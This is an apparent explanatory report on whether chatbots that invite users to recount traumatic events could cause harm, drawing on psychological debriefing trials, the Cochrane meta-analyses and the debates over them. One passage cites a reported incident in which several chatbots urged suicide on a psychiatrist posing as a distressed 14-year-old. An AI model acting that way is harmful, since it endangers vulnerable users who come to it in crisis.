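# Can conversational AI harm people by inviting them to recount painful experiences?

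## What the question means and how harm from help is measured

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mainly for search and office work, but some also tell them about illnesses, deaths and assaults. The chatbot often replies with sympathy and a question that invites the user to say more. Psychologists have tried something similar in debriefing, a structured session, usually single and within days of a trauma, in which people recount the event and their reactions. Debriefing was popular, but in trials it did not prevent lasting symptoms and may have made some people worse. Whether a chatbot's invitation to say more could do the same depends on what exactly the chatbot does, and on what counts as harm when many of the people involved would get better anyway.

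In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager and explains that she will be late because another driver hit her car last night. The chatbot replies that this sounds frightening and asks what she remembers most about the crash.

Her message is a disclosure, meaning that it tells a person or a chatbot about a painful experience. If the chatbot had said it was sorry and drafted the email, it would only have received that disclosure. Instead, it asked about her memories when she had mentioned only the crash itself. Prompting her for detail she had not offered is elicitation. If she then describes the headlights and the noise, and the chatbot asks what went through her mind and what the crash means to her, they are processing the crash, which means working through it by going over its facts, feelings and meaning.

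Receiving, eliciting and processing an account of a painful experience can happen separately. A user may describe the experience without being asked, or a chatbot may ask for one detail and not explore it further. "Are you hurt?" is also elicitation, but it concerns the user's immediate needs, and few people would want chatbots to stop asking it. The distinction matters because researchers have mostly studied these acts in different combinations. A trial of an hour-long debriefing, for example, tests elicitation and processing together, so its result is weak evidence about a chatbot that offers sympathy and then continues helping with an email.

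### How many people confide in chatbots

*Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found estimates ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and gave 27% as its best approximation. The estimates vary partly because of who answers the polls. Those that verified respondents' identity averaged 19%, while the rest averaged 35.8%. Researchers also count different things. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, classed 2.9% of its users' conversations as emotional, which is a share of conversations rather than people. If someone asks for help with code 50 times and with a divorce once, they have used AI for emotional support, but only one of their 51 conversations was emotional.

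The better US polls give fairly similar figures. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Sixteen percent had used AI for information or advice about their mental health in the past year, as had 28% of adults under 30. Those figures include people who only looked up a symptom. Nine percent of adults had talked through personal concerns with AI as if with a companion, which is the use closest to that of the woman with the crash. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a similar share of adults, 10%, said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks down the same survey by age and shows that the share getting emotional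 support falls from 20% of the youngest adults to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

British figures are higher, perhaps because the question was broader. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,028 people and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes, including companionship and social interaction, in the past year. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Use is also growing, at least among the young. Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) reported that the share who had sought mental health advice from AI rose from 13.1% to 19.2% (roughly 8 million people) between two surveys a year apart.

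People who turn to chatbots for help with their mental health are more likely than other users to be in severe distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI seek this kind of help from it, rising to almost half among users in severe distress. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed new patients at a German psychotherapy clinic. Of the 812 who answered, 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and 121 of the 197 who answered a further question had done so in what they considered a personal crisis.

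### Harm as a comparison

Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by an attempt to help, measured against what would have happened without the attempt. That comparison is difficult because reactions to trauma change a great deal on their own.

In the days after a car crash, many people sleep badly, replay the event and flinch at traffic. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting form of this reaction. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, limits the diagnosis to people who have been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, whether directly, as witnesses or in certain other ways. People with PTSD relive the event in nightmares or intrusive memories, avoid reminders of it, have more negative thoughts and feelings than before, and stay on guard. Clinicians can diagnose it only after the symptoms have lasted more than a month.

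Many people with PTSD recover without treatment. *Change in prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Diamond, Airdrie and colleagues, 2022) pooled 78 studies that followed 16,484 adults after a trauma. It excluded treatment trials and samples in which most people had received treatment for PTSD, to approximate the disorder's natural course. One month after the trauma, 27% of people had PTSD. The figure fell to 18% at three months and changed little after that. For children, the meta-analysis *Changes in the prevalence and symptom severity of child post‐traumatic stress disorder* found that the number with PTSD fell by about half between one and six months.

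Some events leave far more people ill, but recovery follows a similar pattern. Neuroscience News' *75% Of Sexual Assault Survivors Have PTSD One Month Later* describes a meta-analysis in which the share with PTSD fell from 75% at one month to 54% at three months and 41% at a year. A useless treatment given to all these survivors at one month would appear, by one year, to have cured nearly half of those who were ill. The woman who mentions last night's crash is at the start of the same period of rapid recovery, so almost anything she does in the next few weeks is likely to get some credit for her recovery.

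A made-up example shows how such a recovery can hide harm. Suppose 100 people have early symptoms after a trauma, and 10 of them would still have symptoms a year later if left alone. Instead, all 100 go through a well-meant session about what happened, and 14 still have symptoms a year later. The session has harmed four people, but the harm is easy to miss because 86 people have recovered, most of the 100 are grateful, and the person who ran the session has watched nearly everyone improve.

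Nobody can identify the four extra cases, because ten of the fourteen people would have been ill anyway and their symptoms don't distinguish them from the others. Four is also a net figure, so the session might have harmed six people and prevented illness in two. Real recovery is less complete than in the example. *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys* covers people who had developed full PTSD, and only 25–40% of those cases had recovered within a year. But a lower recovery rate doesn't make the harm any easier to see. If a session raised the PTSD rate one year after sexual assault from 41% to 45%, its organisers would still see the rate fall by 30 percentage points from its level at one month.

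"Without it" also needs defining when the helper is a chatbot. The woman might otherwise have talked to her sister, or to nobody, or to a chatbot that wrote the email without asking about the crash. A chatbot that asks about the crash could leave her better off than talking to nobody would, but worse off than talking to her sister would. For a company deciding how its model should reply, the most useful comparison is probably with the same chatbot when it doesn't ask the question.

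Writers on chatbots do not always use "iatrogenic" in this comparative sense. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, Ramos, apply the word to a long list of incidents and call their evidence "necessarily anecdotal". In one incident, several chatbots urged suicide on a psychiatrist who was posing as a desperate 14-year-old. Most people would object to that without needing a control group. But if an invitation to talk about a crash did harm, the harm would look exactly like an ordinary failure to recover, so collecting incidents would not reveal it.

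### What a trial can show

A randomised trial supplies the missing comparison by assigning people at random to have the session or not, so that the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Natural recovery should then be similar in both groups, so if they differ a year later by more than chance would readily produce, the session is the likely reason. Comparing people who chose to use chatbots with people who did not gives much weaker evidence. Those who choose them are more often in distress to begin with, which may be the only reason chatbot use is linked to later symptoms.

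Trials need to be large to catch a harm like the one in the example. With 100 people in each group, 14 against 10 is a difference of 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +13. The interval is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. (Strictly, if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference.) This one includes a sizeable benefit, no effect, and a harm three times as large as the one observed. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to roughly +1 to +7, which excludes zero. So a small trial with no significant difference may have missed a harm that would matter a great deal across millions of users.

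Many studies score symptoms on a scale instead of counting who is ill, and the scales differ. To compare them, researchers use the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores. Patients' ages in the German clinic study illustrate the calculation. Patients who had used chatbots for their mental health were 34.9 years old on average, and those who had not were 43.7. The gap is 8.9 years and the spread of ages within the groups is about 13.4 years, so the SMD is 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.81. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.66 the groups overlap heavily. If ages followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the chatbot users would be older than the average non-user. The whole interval lies well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

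The sign of an SMD for symptom scores needs checking, because some papers subtract the treated group's mean from the control group's and others do the reverse. A small SMD can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a session has no effect on 95 people in 100 and raises the symptom scores of the other five by two standard deviations, the SMD is only 0.1, which most readers would overlook.

Satisfaction is not a substitute for any of these measures. In the KFF poll, 85% of those who had used AI for mental health advice were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers. That figure may help predict whether people will come back, but people can be satisfied with help that does harm. In the example, 86 of the 100 people recovered and had good reason to be pleased with a session that did net harm. They could compare how they felt with how they had felt before the session, but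 not with how they would have felt without it.

Complaints have the same weakness. Of the 121 German patients who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, 82 found it unhelpful, but that does not mean it made them worse. Bodner and colleagues cite a British survey in which 11% of people who used AI for mental health support felt more anxious or depressed afterwards. Some of them may have used it because they were already getting worse.

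A person's mood straight after a session is a poor guide to whether it helped or harmed them. People can feel relieved to have talked and still have nightmares a year later. Conversely, patients may leave an early session of exposure therapy shaken and go on to recover. In this treatment, a patient revisits a feared memory repeatedly, in a planned way, until it becomes less distressing.

### Lilienfeld's list

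The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld turned these concerns into a working standard in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007). To count as potentially harmful, a therapy had to be shown in studies to have harmful psychological or physical effects on patients or other people, such as relatives. The effects also had to last, so distress that passed within days did not count, and independent research teams had to replicate them. The incidents that Frances and Ramos gathered would not meet this standard, although some are alarming, because nobody has reproduced them under controlled conditions and followed the people afterwards.

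Lilienfeld judged that debriefing did meet the criteria for his list. He placed its best-known form, critical incident stress debriefing, in the upper of the list's two tiers, for treatments that probably harm some of the people who receive them. The same tier included Scared Straight, a programme that takes teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime.

The list was provisional, and parts of the evidence behind it now look weaker. In *Potentially harmful therapies*, Williams, Botanov and colleagues re-examined the studies Lilienfeld had relied on. They checked, among other things, whether the results had been reported correctly and whether the samples were large enough to support them. They found evidence of harm for some of the therapies, but most of their measures gave ambiguous results. Debriefing's place on the list is therefore a reason to examine its trials closely, but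 whether it causes harm has to be judged from the trials themselves.

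## Debriefing after trauma: the practice and its first trials, 1983 to 2000

In 1983 the American psychologist Jeffrey Mitchell described a procedure he called critical incident stress debriefing in a journal for ambulance services. After an especially distressing call, the crew would meet for a structured session to go over what had happened. Mitchell presented this as support for normal people who had been through an abnormal event. It was not therapy, and people could attend whether or not they had symptoms. The aim was to reduce their distress and prevent later illness, including PTSD.

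Armies had done something similar before. *The Effectiveness of Psychological Debriefing for Victims of Acute Burn Trauma* (Bisson, 2000) describes how General Marshall, the US Army's chief historian in the Second World War, gathered soldiers on the battlefield to reconstruct the fighting. Marshall mainly wanted information, but noticed that the meetings seemed to lift morale. Jonathan Bisson, a psychiatrist who had used debriefing before running one of the trials below, found little theory behind the civilian version and thought its success owed more to a general wish to do something for people in need.

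### What happens in a session

According to the emergency physician Bryan Bledsoe, a debriefing typically consists of one group session 24 to 72 hours after the event. *Emergency Psychiatry*, a review of the practice, describes sessions of up to three hours, ideally led by a trained colleague of the participants with support from a mental health professional. Mitchell's first version had six phases, and the standard version adds a separate phase for thoughts. Some of the questions below come from a very similar procedure that the Norwegian psychologist Atle Dyregrov published in 1989.

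1. Introduction. The leaders explain the purpose and promise confidentiality. Participants have to say why they are there and what part they played in the event, but nothing more. This should make them feel safe and give them confidence in the leaders.
2. Facts. Each participant describes what happened, including what they saw, heard and smelled. Dyregrov also has leaders ask whether they had expected it, since a rescuer who comes upon injured children without warning may react more strongly and not understand why.
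3. Thoughts. The leaders ask what went through people's minds, for example when they first realised that they were injured, and what they did next. The answers should help them to put their reactions in perspective and fit the event into the rest of their experience.
4. Reactions. This is usually the longest phase. The leaders ask about fear, helplessness, guilt and anger, both at the time and since, in the belief that expressing these feelings will release them.
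5. Symptoms. Participants describe any symptoms that they have had during or after the event, such as poor sleep. This gives the leaders something concrete to explain.
6. Teaching. The leaders say that such symptoms are a normal response to stress, and describe others that may follow. Someone who expects nightmares may find them less alarming.
7. Re-entry. Participants ask questions and discuss what to do next. In Dyregrov's version they may also get a leaflet, with advice to seek help if, for instance, their symptoms haven't eased after four to six weeks.

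The first five phases are mostly elicitation and processing. Their questions resemble those of the chatbot that asked the woman what she remembered most about her crash and what went through her mind. The last two phases are mainly reassurance and advice, so we can't tell from a trial of the whole session which part had an effect.

Some of the case for recounting came from research on fear. The psychologist Stanley Rachman argued in 1980 that people get over a disturbing experience more easily if they engage with the memory and rehearse it calmly and repeatedly. He counted refusing to talk about the experience as an obstacle, but also exposure that was uncontrolled or too brief. A single debriefing session soon after a trauma might well be both. Bisson suggests that debriefing could do harm in this way, by bringing the memory back intensely and ending before the person has had time to get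 used to it.

### How the practice spread

Debriefing soon spread beyond ambulance workers. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) lists accounts of its use with police officers after shootings, train drivers who had seen people jump in front of their trains, jurors in disturbing murder trials and medical students whose patients had died. Hospitals offered it to patients with burns and to the families of children having bone marrow transplants. Some emergency plans in Scandinavia included it as standard. By the time Bisson designed the burns trial, people were calling for the British Army to use it routinely after major traumatic events.

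Debriefing was usually voluntary, but some UK police forces made it compulsory, as did banks in the UK and Australia for certain employees. Employers assumed that it could prevent PTSD and that offering it might protect them from lawsuits by staff who became ill. Mitchell had designed the session for groups of emergency workers, and later argued that it should only ever be one part of a larger programme of support. As debriefing spread, many practitioners used it alone, and some used it with individual patients who had just been injured.

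Most people who attended a debriefing liked it. Bisson's thesis describes a Norwegian study of part-time firefighters after a fatal hotel fire, in which 38 of the 39 who attended a debriefing called it useful, but their traumatic stress scores were no better than those of colleagues who had only talked among themselves. After an earthquake in Australia, 80% of the emergency and relief workers who attended a debriefing found it helpful, but over the next two years they recovered no faster than those who had not attended one. Neither study randomly assigned people to debriefing.

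A small British trial of 1996 hints that people valued the chance to talk. About two weeks after a miscarriage, 21 women had an hour's debriefing and 19 did not. Of the debriefed women, 71% felt that they had been given a chance to talk about their feelings, against 29% of the others. The debriefed women rated the session's helpfulness at 74 out of 100 on average, but four months later the two groups were equally distressed.

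By then debriefing had been in use for 13 years, with very little evidence from randomised trials.

### Burn patients in Wales

In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) reported the result that most strongly suggested harm. They randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to a debriefing or to no intervention, and interviewed 110 of them 3 and 13 months later. At 13 months, 16 people (26%) in the debriefing group had PTSD, compared with 4 (9%) in the control group.

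According to the thesis, the patients had spent at least a day in the regional burns unit for South Wales, often after industrial accidents, and three-quarters were men. Most of the burns were fairly small, covering about 5% of the body on average. The debriefings followed Dyregrov's method, with some added time for physical worries. They took place two to 19 days after the burn, with an average of six, and lasted about 45 minutes. A research psychiatrist or one of five specially trained burns nurses led each session, with the patient alone or with a partner or relative. Bisson did the follow-up interviews without knowing who had been debriefed.

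The thesis covers only the 103 people who completed every stage, and its figures differ slightly from those in the paper. In the debriefing group, 15 people had PTSD and 42 did not, compared with 5 and 41 in the control group. The odds of having PTSD were therefore 2.9 times as high after debriefing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 8.8. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result is just about compatible with no effect, and also with a very large harm.

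A bigger problem is that the two groups differed from the start. The table shows some of the differences, using the thesis's figures. The trauma score comes from the Impact of Event Scale, a questionnaire about intrusive memories and avoidance that is scored from 0 to 75.

| | Debriefing (57 people) | No debriefing (46 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Other people hurt in the same event | 25% | 4% |
| Believed their life was in danger | 54% | 37% |
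| Shocked by the severity of the event | 81% | 57% |
| Average share of body burned | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Average trauma score at the start | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Average trauma score at 13 months | 19.5 | 9.6 |
| PTSD at 13 months | 26% | 11% |

So the people who had the debriefing had generally been through something worse. This may have been chance, but Bisson mentions that the person recruiting patients held the list showing which group each would join, and may have steered some of the more distressed patients towards the debriefing, perhaps unintentionally. The analysis also left out seven people who were due to have a debriefing but never attended, which makes the comparison a little less random still.

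Bisson concluded that debriefing had most likely made no difference, and that differences in the groups' initial distress and burn severity explained the gap. There is some support for this, because when Bisson adjusted for both the initial trauma score and the size of the burn, debriefing no longer had a significant effect on the trauma score at 13 months (p = 0.30). But adjusting for the initial score alone left a clear difference (p = 0.009), and the initial scores were less than one point apart, which can hardly account for a gap of ten points a year later. Either the severity of the events or the debriefing might explain the gap, but a trial of 103 people with groups this uneven can't show which.

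If the debriefing did harm, it did so mainly by hindering recovery. The control group's average trauma score fell by more than a third over the year, while the debriefing group's rose slightly. Of the debriefed patients who rated the session, 52% called it "definitely useful", but their ratings were unrelated to how they fared.

The trial provides little evidence about recounting itself, because it compared a whole session, including reassurance and advice, with no session. Longer debriefings were associated with worse PTSD scores at 13 months (a correlation of 0.49), but this is weaker evidence that more recounting did more harm than it seems, because longer debriefings were almost as strongly associated with higher distress before the session. Bisson's explanation is that patients with few symptoms had little to talk about.

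### Road accidents in Oxford

Hobbs, Mayou and colleagues (1996), in *A randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing*, tested debriefing in a situation closer to that of the woman with the crash. They recruited 106 people from the wards of the John Radcliffe Hospital in Oxford after road accidents, leaving out anyone who couldn't remember the accident or had no psychological symptoms. Del Mar (2002), in *Should we debrief and counsel people who have had psychological shock?*, notes that 66 were men and that most had been driving a car.

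Fifty-four people had an hour's debriefing, mostly within 24 to 48 hours of the accident, and 52 had none. In the session, a researcher went through the accident in detail with the patient and encouraged them to express their feelings and examine how they had perceived it. The researcher then described common reactions, advised the patient to keep talking about the accident and to return gradually to normal travel, and gave them a leaflet with the same advice.

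Four months later, neither group had improved significantly. The average trauma score had gone from 15.1 to 16.0 in the debriefing group and from 15.3 to 12.9 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the debriefing group did significantly worse on two parts of a questionnaire about general psychiatric symptoms. Hobbs and colleagues saw no evidence that debriefing had helped and some indication that it might have been a disadvantage.

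By this point 22% of the debriefing group had dropped out, against 6% of the control group. Their absence would make debriefing look worse than it was if most of them had recovered and lost interest, or better if they had left because they couldn't bear to discuss the accident again. The dropouts had resembled the other participants at the start, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows how they were at four months. The debriefing group had also had more severe injuries and longer hospital stays, and Bisson adds that the people who gave the debriefings also did the follow-up assessments, so they knew who had been debriefed.

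The follow-up three years after the accidents made a stronger case for harm. Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, reached 61 of the original 106 people, 30 from the debriefing group and 31 from the control group. Overall, the two groups' trauma scores did not differ significantly. They then looked separately at people who had scored 24 or more shortly after the accident, roughly the top quarter. In this subgroup, those who had been debriefed still had symptoms, while those in the control group had recovered and scored about the same as people who had never been very distressed. The gap had already appeared at four months. Among people with low initial scores, debriefing made no difference.

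This finding is important if it is right, because the people most troubled by an accident are probably the ones a sympathetic listener would most want to invite to talk. It also fits the possibility that an average can hide serious harm to a few people. But it rests on 17 people, eight of whom had been debriefed. Those eight also had more severe injuries than the other nine, especially to their arms and legs. Adjusting for injuries one measure at a time weakened the result but didn't remove it (all p-values were below 0.07). With so few people, such adjustments can't do much to correct for the difference in injuries.

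The other results at three years make it harder to dismiss the injuries as an explanation. The debriefing group reported more pain, worse physical recovery and more money problems, and 20% of them (six people) had major chronic health problems, compared with 3% of the control group (one person). Lasting distress can make pain worse and keep people off work, so debriefing might conceivably have contributed to these results. A simpler explanation is that the debriefing group had been more badly hurt in ways that the injury scores did not fully capture. Mayou and colleagues adjusted for those scores, found that the differences in pain and everyday functioning largely remained, and therefore took the results as evidence of harm.

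The researchers offered two possible explanations for the harm. Going back over the accident so early might disturb normal recovery, or the advice to keep talking might lead people to dwell on the accident instead of putting it behind them. In the second case, the harm would come from what patients did in the following weeks rather than from the hour of recounting. The trial can't separate the two explanations, because everyone in the debriefing group both recounted the accident and was advised to keep talking. It also didn't test Mitchell's own method, which was longer, more structured and meant for groups of emergency workers. The trial is still one of the closest comparisons available for a chatbot that questions someone about last night's crash, since that user is also alone and unprepared for the conversation.

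### Victims of violent crime

Suzanna Rose, Chris Brewin and two co-workers published a third trial in 1999, which Bisson's thesis summarises. They randomly assigned 157 victims of violent crime, three-quarters of them men, to one of three groups. The first group had only an assessment, the second also had education about common reactions to trauma, and the third had education and an hour's debriefing based on Mitchell's model. The session took place about three weeks after the crime, much later than in Oxford, and the follow-ups were at six and 11 months.

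| | Average trauma score at the start | At 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 28.0 | 15.9 |
| Education | 24.2 | 14.7 |
| Education and debriefing | 28.5 | 15.9 |

All three groups improved a great deal, with no significant differences between them in PTSD symptoms or depression.

This trial is the most informative of the three about recounting because only it compared debriefing with education. Both groups learned about normal reactions to trauma, but only the debriefing group went over the crime in a session designed for the purpose. Adding the debriefing made no visible difference. The groups were also more alike at the start than in Wales or Oxford, which reduced that source of bias, and the apparent harm disappeared. This gives some support to Bisson's view that the burns result came mostly from the imbalance, but the later timing or the kind of trauma could also explain the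 change.

The trial has its own weaknesses. Only 92 of the 157 people completed it, and it measured their symptoms by questionnaire instead of by interview. The assessment may also have made the groups harder to compare, because questions about the crime could have served as a partial debriefing for everyone in the trial. Bisson had avoided interviewing the burn patients at the start for fear that a long interview would have this effect.

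It was also too small to rule out a modest harm. If the 92 people were spread evenly over the three groups, the difference between debriefing and assessment alone at 11 months would be zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about nine points either way. That interval narrowly excludes a harm as large as the ten-point gap in the burns trial, but it doesn't exclude a harm half that size.

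## The Cochrane reviews and the dispute over them, 1997 to today

Small trials like those in Wales and Oxford can't settle much on their own. A meta-analysis combines the results of such trials into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In 1997 Suzanna Rose, Jonathan Bisson and the psychiatrist Simon Wessely began doing this for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Rose had run the trial with victims of violent crime, and Bisson the one with burn patients. Rachel Churchill joined them for the later updates. The latest full version is dated 2002 but covers trials up to early 2005.

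Rose and colleagues looked for trials in which people aged 16 or over had a single session within a month of a trauma, in which they went over the event and their reactions. They found 15, most of poor quality. On a general quality scale with a maximum of 46, the trials scored from 8 to 38. The burns trial scored 23 and the Oxford trial 15. They judged nine trials similar enough to use in their calculations. The other six were three trials of debriefing after childbirth, two trials from 1979, and one that assigned soldiers by platoon. Each average for PTSD symptoms is based on five trials at most.

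| Follow-up | Trials | People | SMD for PTSD symptoms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 months | 5 | 356 | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 6 to 13 months | 3 | 265 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 3 years | 1 | 61 | 0.17 | −0.34 to 0.67 |

A positive SMD here means that the debriefing groups had worse symptoms than the control groups. The web summary by Rose and colleagues misprints the first interval as 0.10 to 0.32, which would exclude zero and turn an unclear result into evidence of early harm. The data tables in the full review give the lower limit as −0.10, and an interval of this kind should be symmetrical around its estimate, here 0.11, as −0.10 to 0.32 is.

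Even the estimate of 0.11 is probably weak evidence about debriefing, because the debriefing groups' scores were already 0.12 worse at the start. The result at 6 to 13 months is harder to explain this way, but it comes mostly from the burns trial, where the SMD was 0.55, compared with 0.06 and 0.09 in the other two trials. Without the burns trial, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.38.

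The burns trial also supplied the review's only significant result for the diagnosis of PTSD. At 13 months, the odds of having it were 2.5 times as high after debriefing (interval 1.24 to 5.09). Rose and colleagues counted 36 cases among the 77 people assigned to debriefing and 14 among the 56 controls, although Bisson's team had diagnosed only 16 and 4. The extra cases match the numbers of dropouts (20 and 10), so the reviewers seem to have counted every dropout as a case of PTSD. Researchers sometimes do this to keep dropouts in the results, but here it produces a narrower interval than the interviews alone could support. It also counts against debriefing whenever more people leave the debriefing group, as they did in all four trials with figures on this. Overall, 25% of people in the debriefing groups dropped out, compared with 15% of the controls.

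The debriefing groups also had worse depression scores at 6 to 13 months (SMD 0.33, interval 0.09 to 0.58). This figure may be unreliable, because it includes a clear difference in depression for Rose's crime trial, although the trial itself had reported none. Another of the review's tables repeats that trial's PTSD scores as its depression scores, which must be a copying error.

The reviewers concluded that "compulsory debriefing of victims of trauma should cease", adding "pending further evidence" in the full text. This advice holds even without the finding of harm, because an employer who makes staff attend a session about a traumatic event at work needs some reason to expect a benefit, and the trials gave none.

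*Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (van Emmerik, Kamphuis and colleagues, 2002), a second meta-analysis from the same year, measured how much each group improved over time, so larger numbers are better. PTSD symptoms improved by 0.47 with no intervention, by 0.65 after other interventions, such as education, and by only 0.13 after critical incident stress debriefing. This is weak evidence that debriefing slowed recovery, because its confidence interval (−0.29 to 0.55) includes the figure for no intervention. The analysis also used several of the same trials as the Cochrane review. Van Emmerik and colleagues concluded only that debriefing did not improve on natural recovery.

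### Separating feelings from information

Neither meta-analysis could show which part of a debriefing mattered. Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tested parts of Mitchell's procedure separately. They recruited 236 people in the Amsterdam area after an assault or accident and randomly assigned them to emotional debriefing, educational debriefing or no debriefing. In the emotional version, participants described the facts, recalled their first thoughts and reconstructed the event and their feelings in detail, but the psychologist did not discuss symptoms or teach them about stress. The educational version covered the facts, first thoughts, symptoms and teaching about stress, but left out the detailed work on feelings.

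Each session lasted 45 minutes to an hour and took place about two weeks after the event. The researchers waited for ethical reasons, since many people then suspected that holding sessions too early had contributed to the harm in previous trials. Interviewers who didn't know which group each participant was in scored the participants' PTSD symptoms from 0 to 68.

| Average PTSD score | Emotional debriefing | Educational debriefing | No debriefing |
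|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 19.9 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| 2 weeks after | 18.1 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| 6 weeks after | 14.4 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| 6 months after | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

All three groups recovered, with no significant differences between them (p = 0.33). The emotional group was doing worst at six weeks, but more than half of the gap between it and the control group existed before the session.

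The exception was a subgroup of 59 people who had at least two symptoms of high arousal at the start, such as poor sleep, irritability or startling easily. Six weeks later, those who received the emotional debriefing had significantly more PTSD symptoms than similar people in the control group (p = 0.005). The educational debriefing had no such effect. By six months the difference was no longer significant.

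This result agrees only partly with the Oxford follow-up, where the most distressed patients also did badly after debriefing. The Oxford researchers chose their subgroup using a questionnaire about intrusive memories and avoidance, but when Sijbrandij and colleagues looked at people with high intrusion or high avoidance, debriefing made no difference. Another difference is that the harm in Oxford seemed to last for three years. The Dutch subgroup also had only about 20 people in each arm, and the analysis covered three kinds of symptom, two kinds of debriefing and three follow-ups. If those amounted to 18 independent tests, at least one p-value of 0.005 or lower would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

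Still, a chatbot that asks what someone felt during a crash and offers no information about what to expect resembles the emotional debriefing more than a full session. The emotional debriefing was harmless for most people. If it hurt anyone, it was probably people who were already on edge, and a chatbot would have little way of knowing that someone asking for help with an email hasn't slept.

### The objections

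Defenders of debriefing argue that the Cochrane review condemned a practice Mitchell never proposed. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) sets out their complaint that the burns and road accident trials tested debriefing on individual members of the public instead of working teams. They also object that the people who ran the sessions often had little training and went through the event in detail, when a brief overview would have been closer to Mitchell's original method.

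Rose and colleagues largely conceded the point about groups, writing that they were "unable to comment" on group debriefing or on debriefing after disasters. In 2003 the psychologist Colin Elliott complained that people were citing the review as proof that no debriefing worked, and the reviewers changed their conclusion to specify single sessions with individuals. But the psychologist Justin Kenardy pointed out, in a comment that Cochrane published with the review, that a lack of trials does not support Mitchell's version either.

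This objection is strong for ambulance services but much less reassuring about chatbots, because the supposed misuse of debriefing is the version that resembles a chatbot conversation.

Another objection is that the evidence of harm depends on very few trials. The science writer Hilda Bastian argued in PLOS Blogs' *A Classic Case of Science “He Said”, “She Said”* that the first Cochrane review's finding of harm came mostly from the burns trial, which had stopped early, ended up with groups of unequal size and risk, and lost more than a fifth of its participants. In 2013, reviewers for a US government health agency had excluded most debriefing trials because their quality was too low. Bastian also did a quick search for later trials of similar single sessions and found five in adults and two in children. None found harm, and some found a benefit.

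The recalculation above supports Bastian on the burns trial, since without that trial the pooled harm at 6 to 13 months almost disappears. That leaves the Oxford follow-up, with its subgroup of 17 people. Rose and colleagues replied to some of the doubts about the burns trial by noting that adjusting for the patients' initial distress did not change its result. Stileman and Jones write that adjustment eliminated the harm. The two statements refer to different adjustments, since the effect disappeared only when burn size was included.

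Bastian's third complaint is that Bisson ran the burns trial and then helped to review it. Rose had the same conflict with the crime trial, and both declared it. The burns trial tied for the top score, 22 out of 26, on a quality scale made specially for debriefing studies, and Bisson was one of the two reviewers who settled disagreements over those scores. That was a bad arrangement, but it probably had little effect on the averages, because trials were weighted by statistical precision and not by quality score. It's also hard to see why either reviewer would exaggerate the harm. Bisson had concluded that debriefing most likely made no difference to the burn patients, and Rose's trial pulls the average towards zero.

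### Debriefing in groups

The psychiatrist Martin Deahl argued in 2000 that a rigorous trial of group debriefing would be extremely difficult because disasters and wars are chaotic, and that it might be unethical to deny people a session they found helpful. Nobody had tried one by then, according to *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*. Researchers have since run several such trials, mostly with soldiers. The table shows the five randomised trials that Stileman and Jones analysed, with intervals calculated from their standard errors. As in the Cochrane figures, a positive SMD means worse PTSD symptoms after debriefing.

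| Trial | Participants | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues, 2008 | US peacekeepers | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 |
| Adler and colleagues, 2009 | US soldiers back from Iraq, those with the most combat exposure | −0.21 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2012 | Chinese military rescuers | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.11 |
| Tuckey and Scott, 2014 | Australian volunteer firefighters | 0.15 | −0.48 to 0.78 |
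| Grundlingh and colleagues, 2017 | Researchers who interviewed children about violence in Uganda | 0.62 | 0.07 to 1.17 |

The peacekeeper trial shows that Deahl was too pessimistic. Its organisers divided 1,050 soldiers into 62 groups and assigned each group to debriefing, stress education or a survey only. Trained professionals followed Mitchell's method, and the researchers taped the sessions to check that they did. Overall, debriefing made no difference. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals*, a 2026 review, describes small benefits in both of Adler's trials among soldiers under high occupational stress. That is roughly the opposite of the Oxford result, although a soldier who has seen a lot of combat may not have many symptoms.

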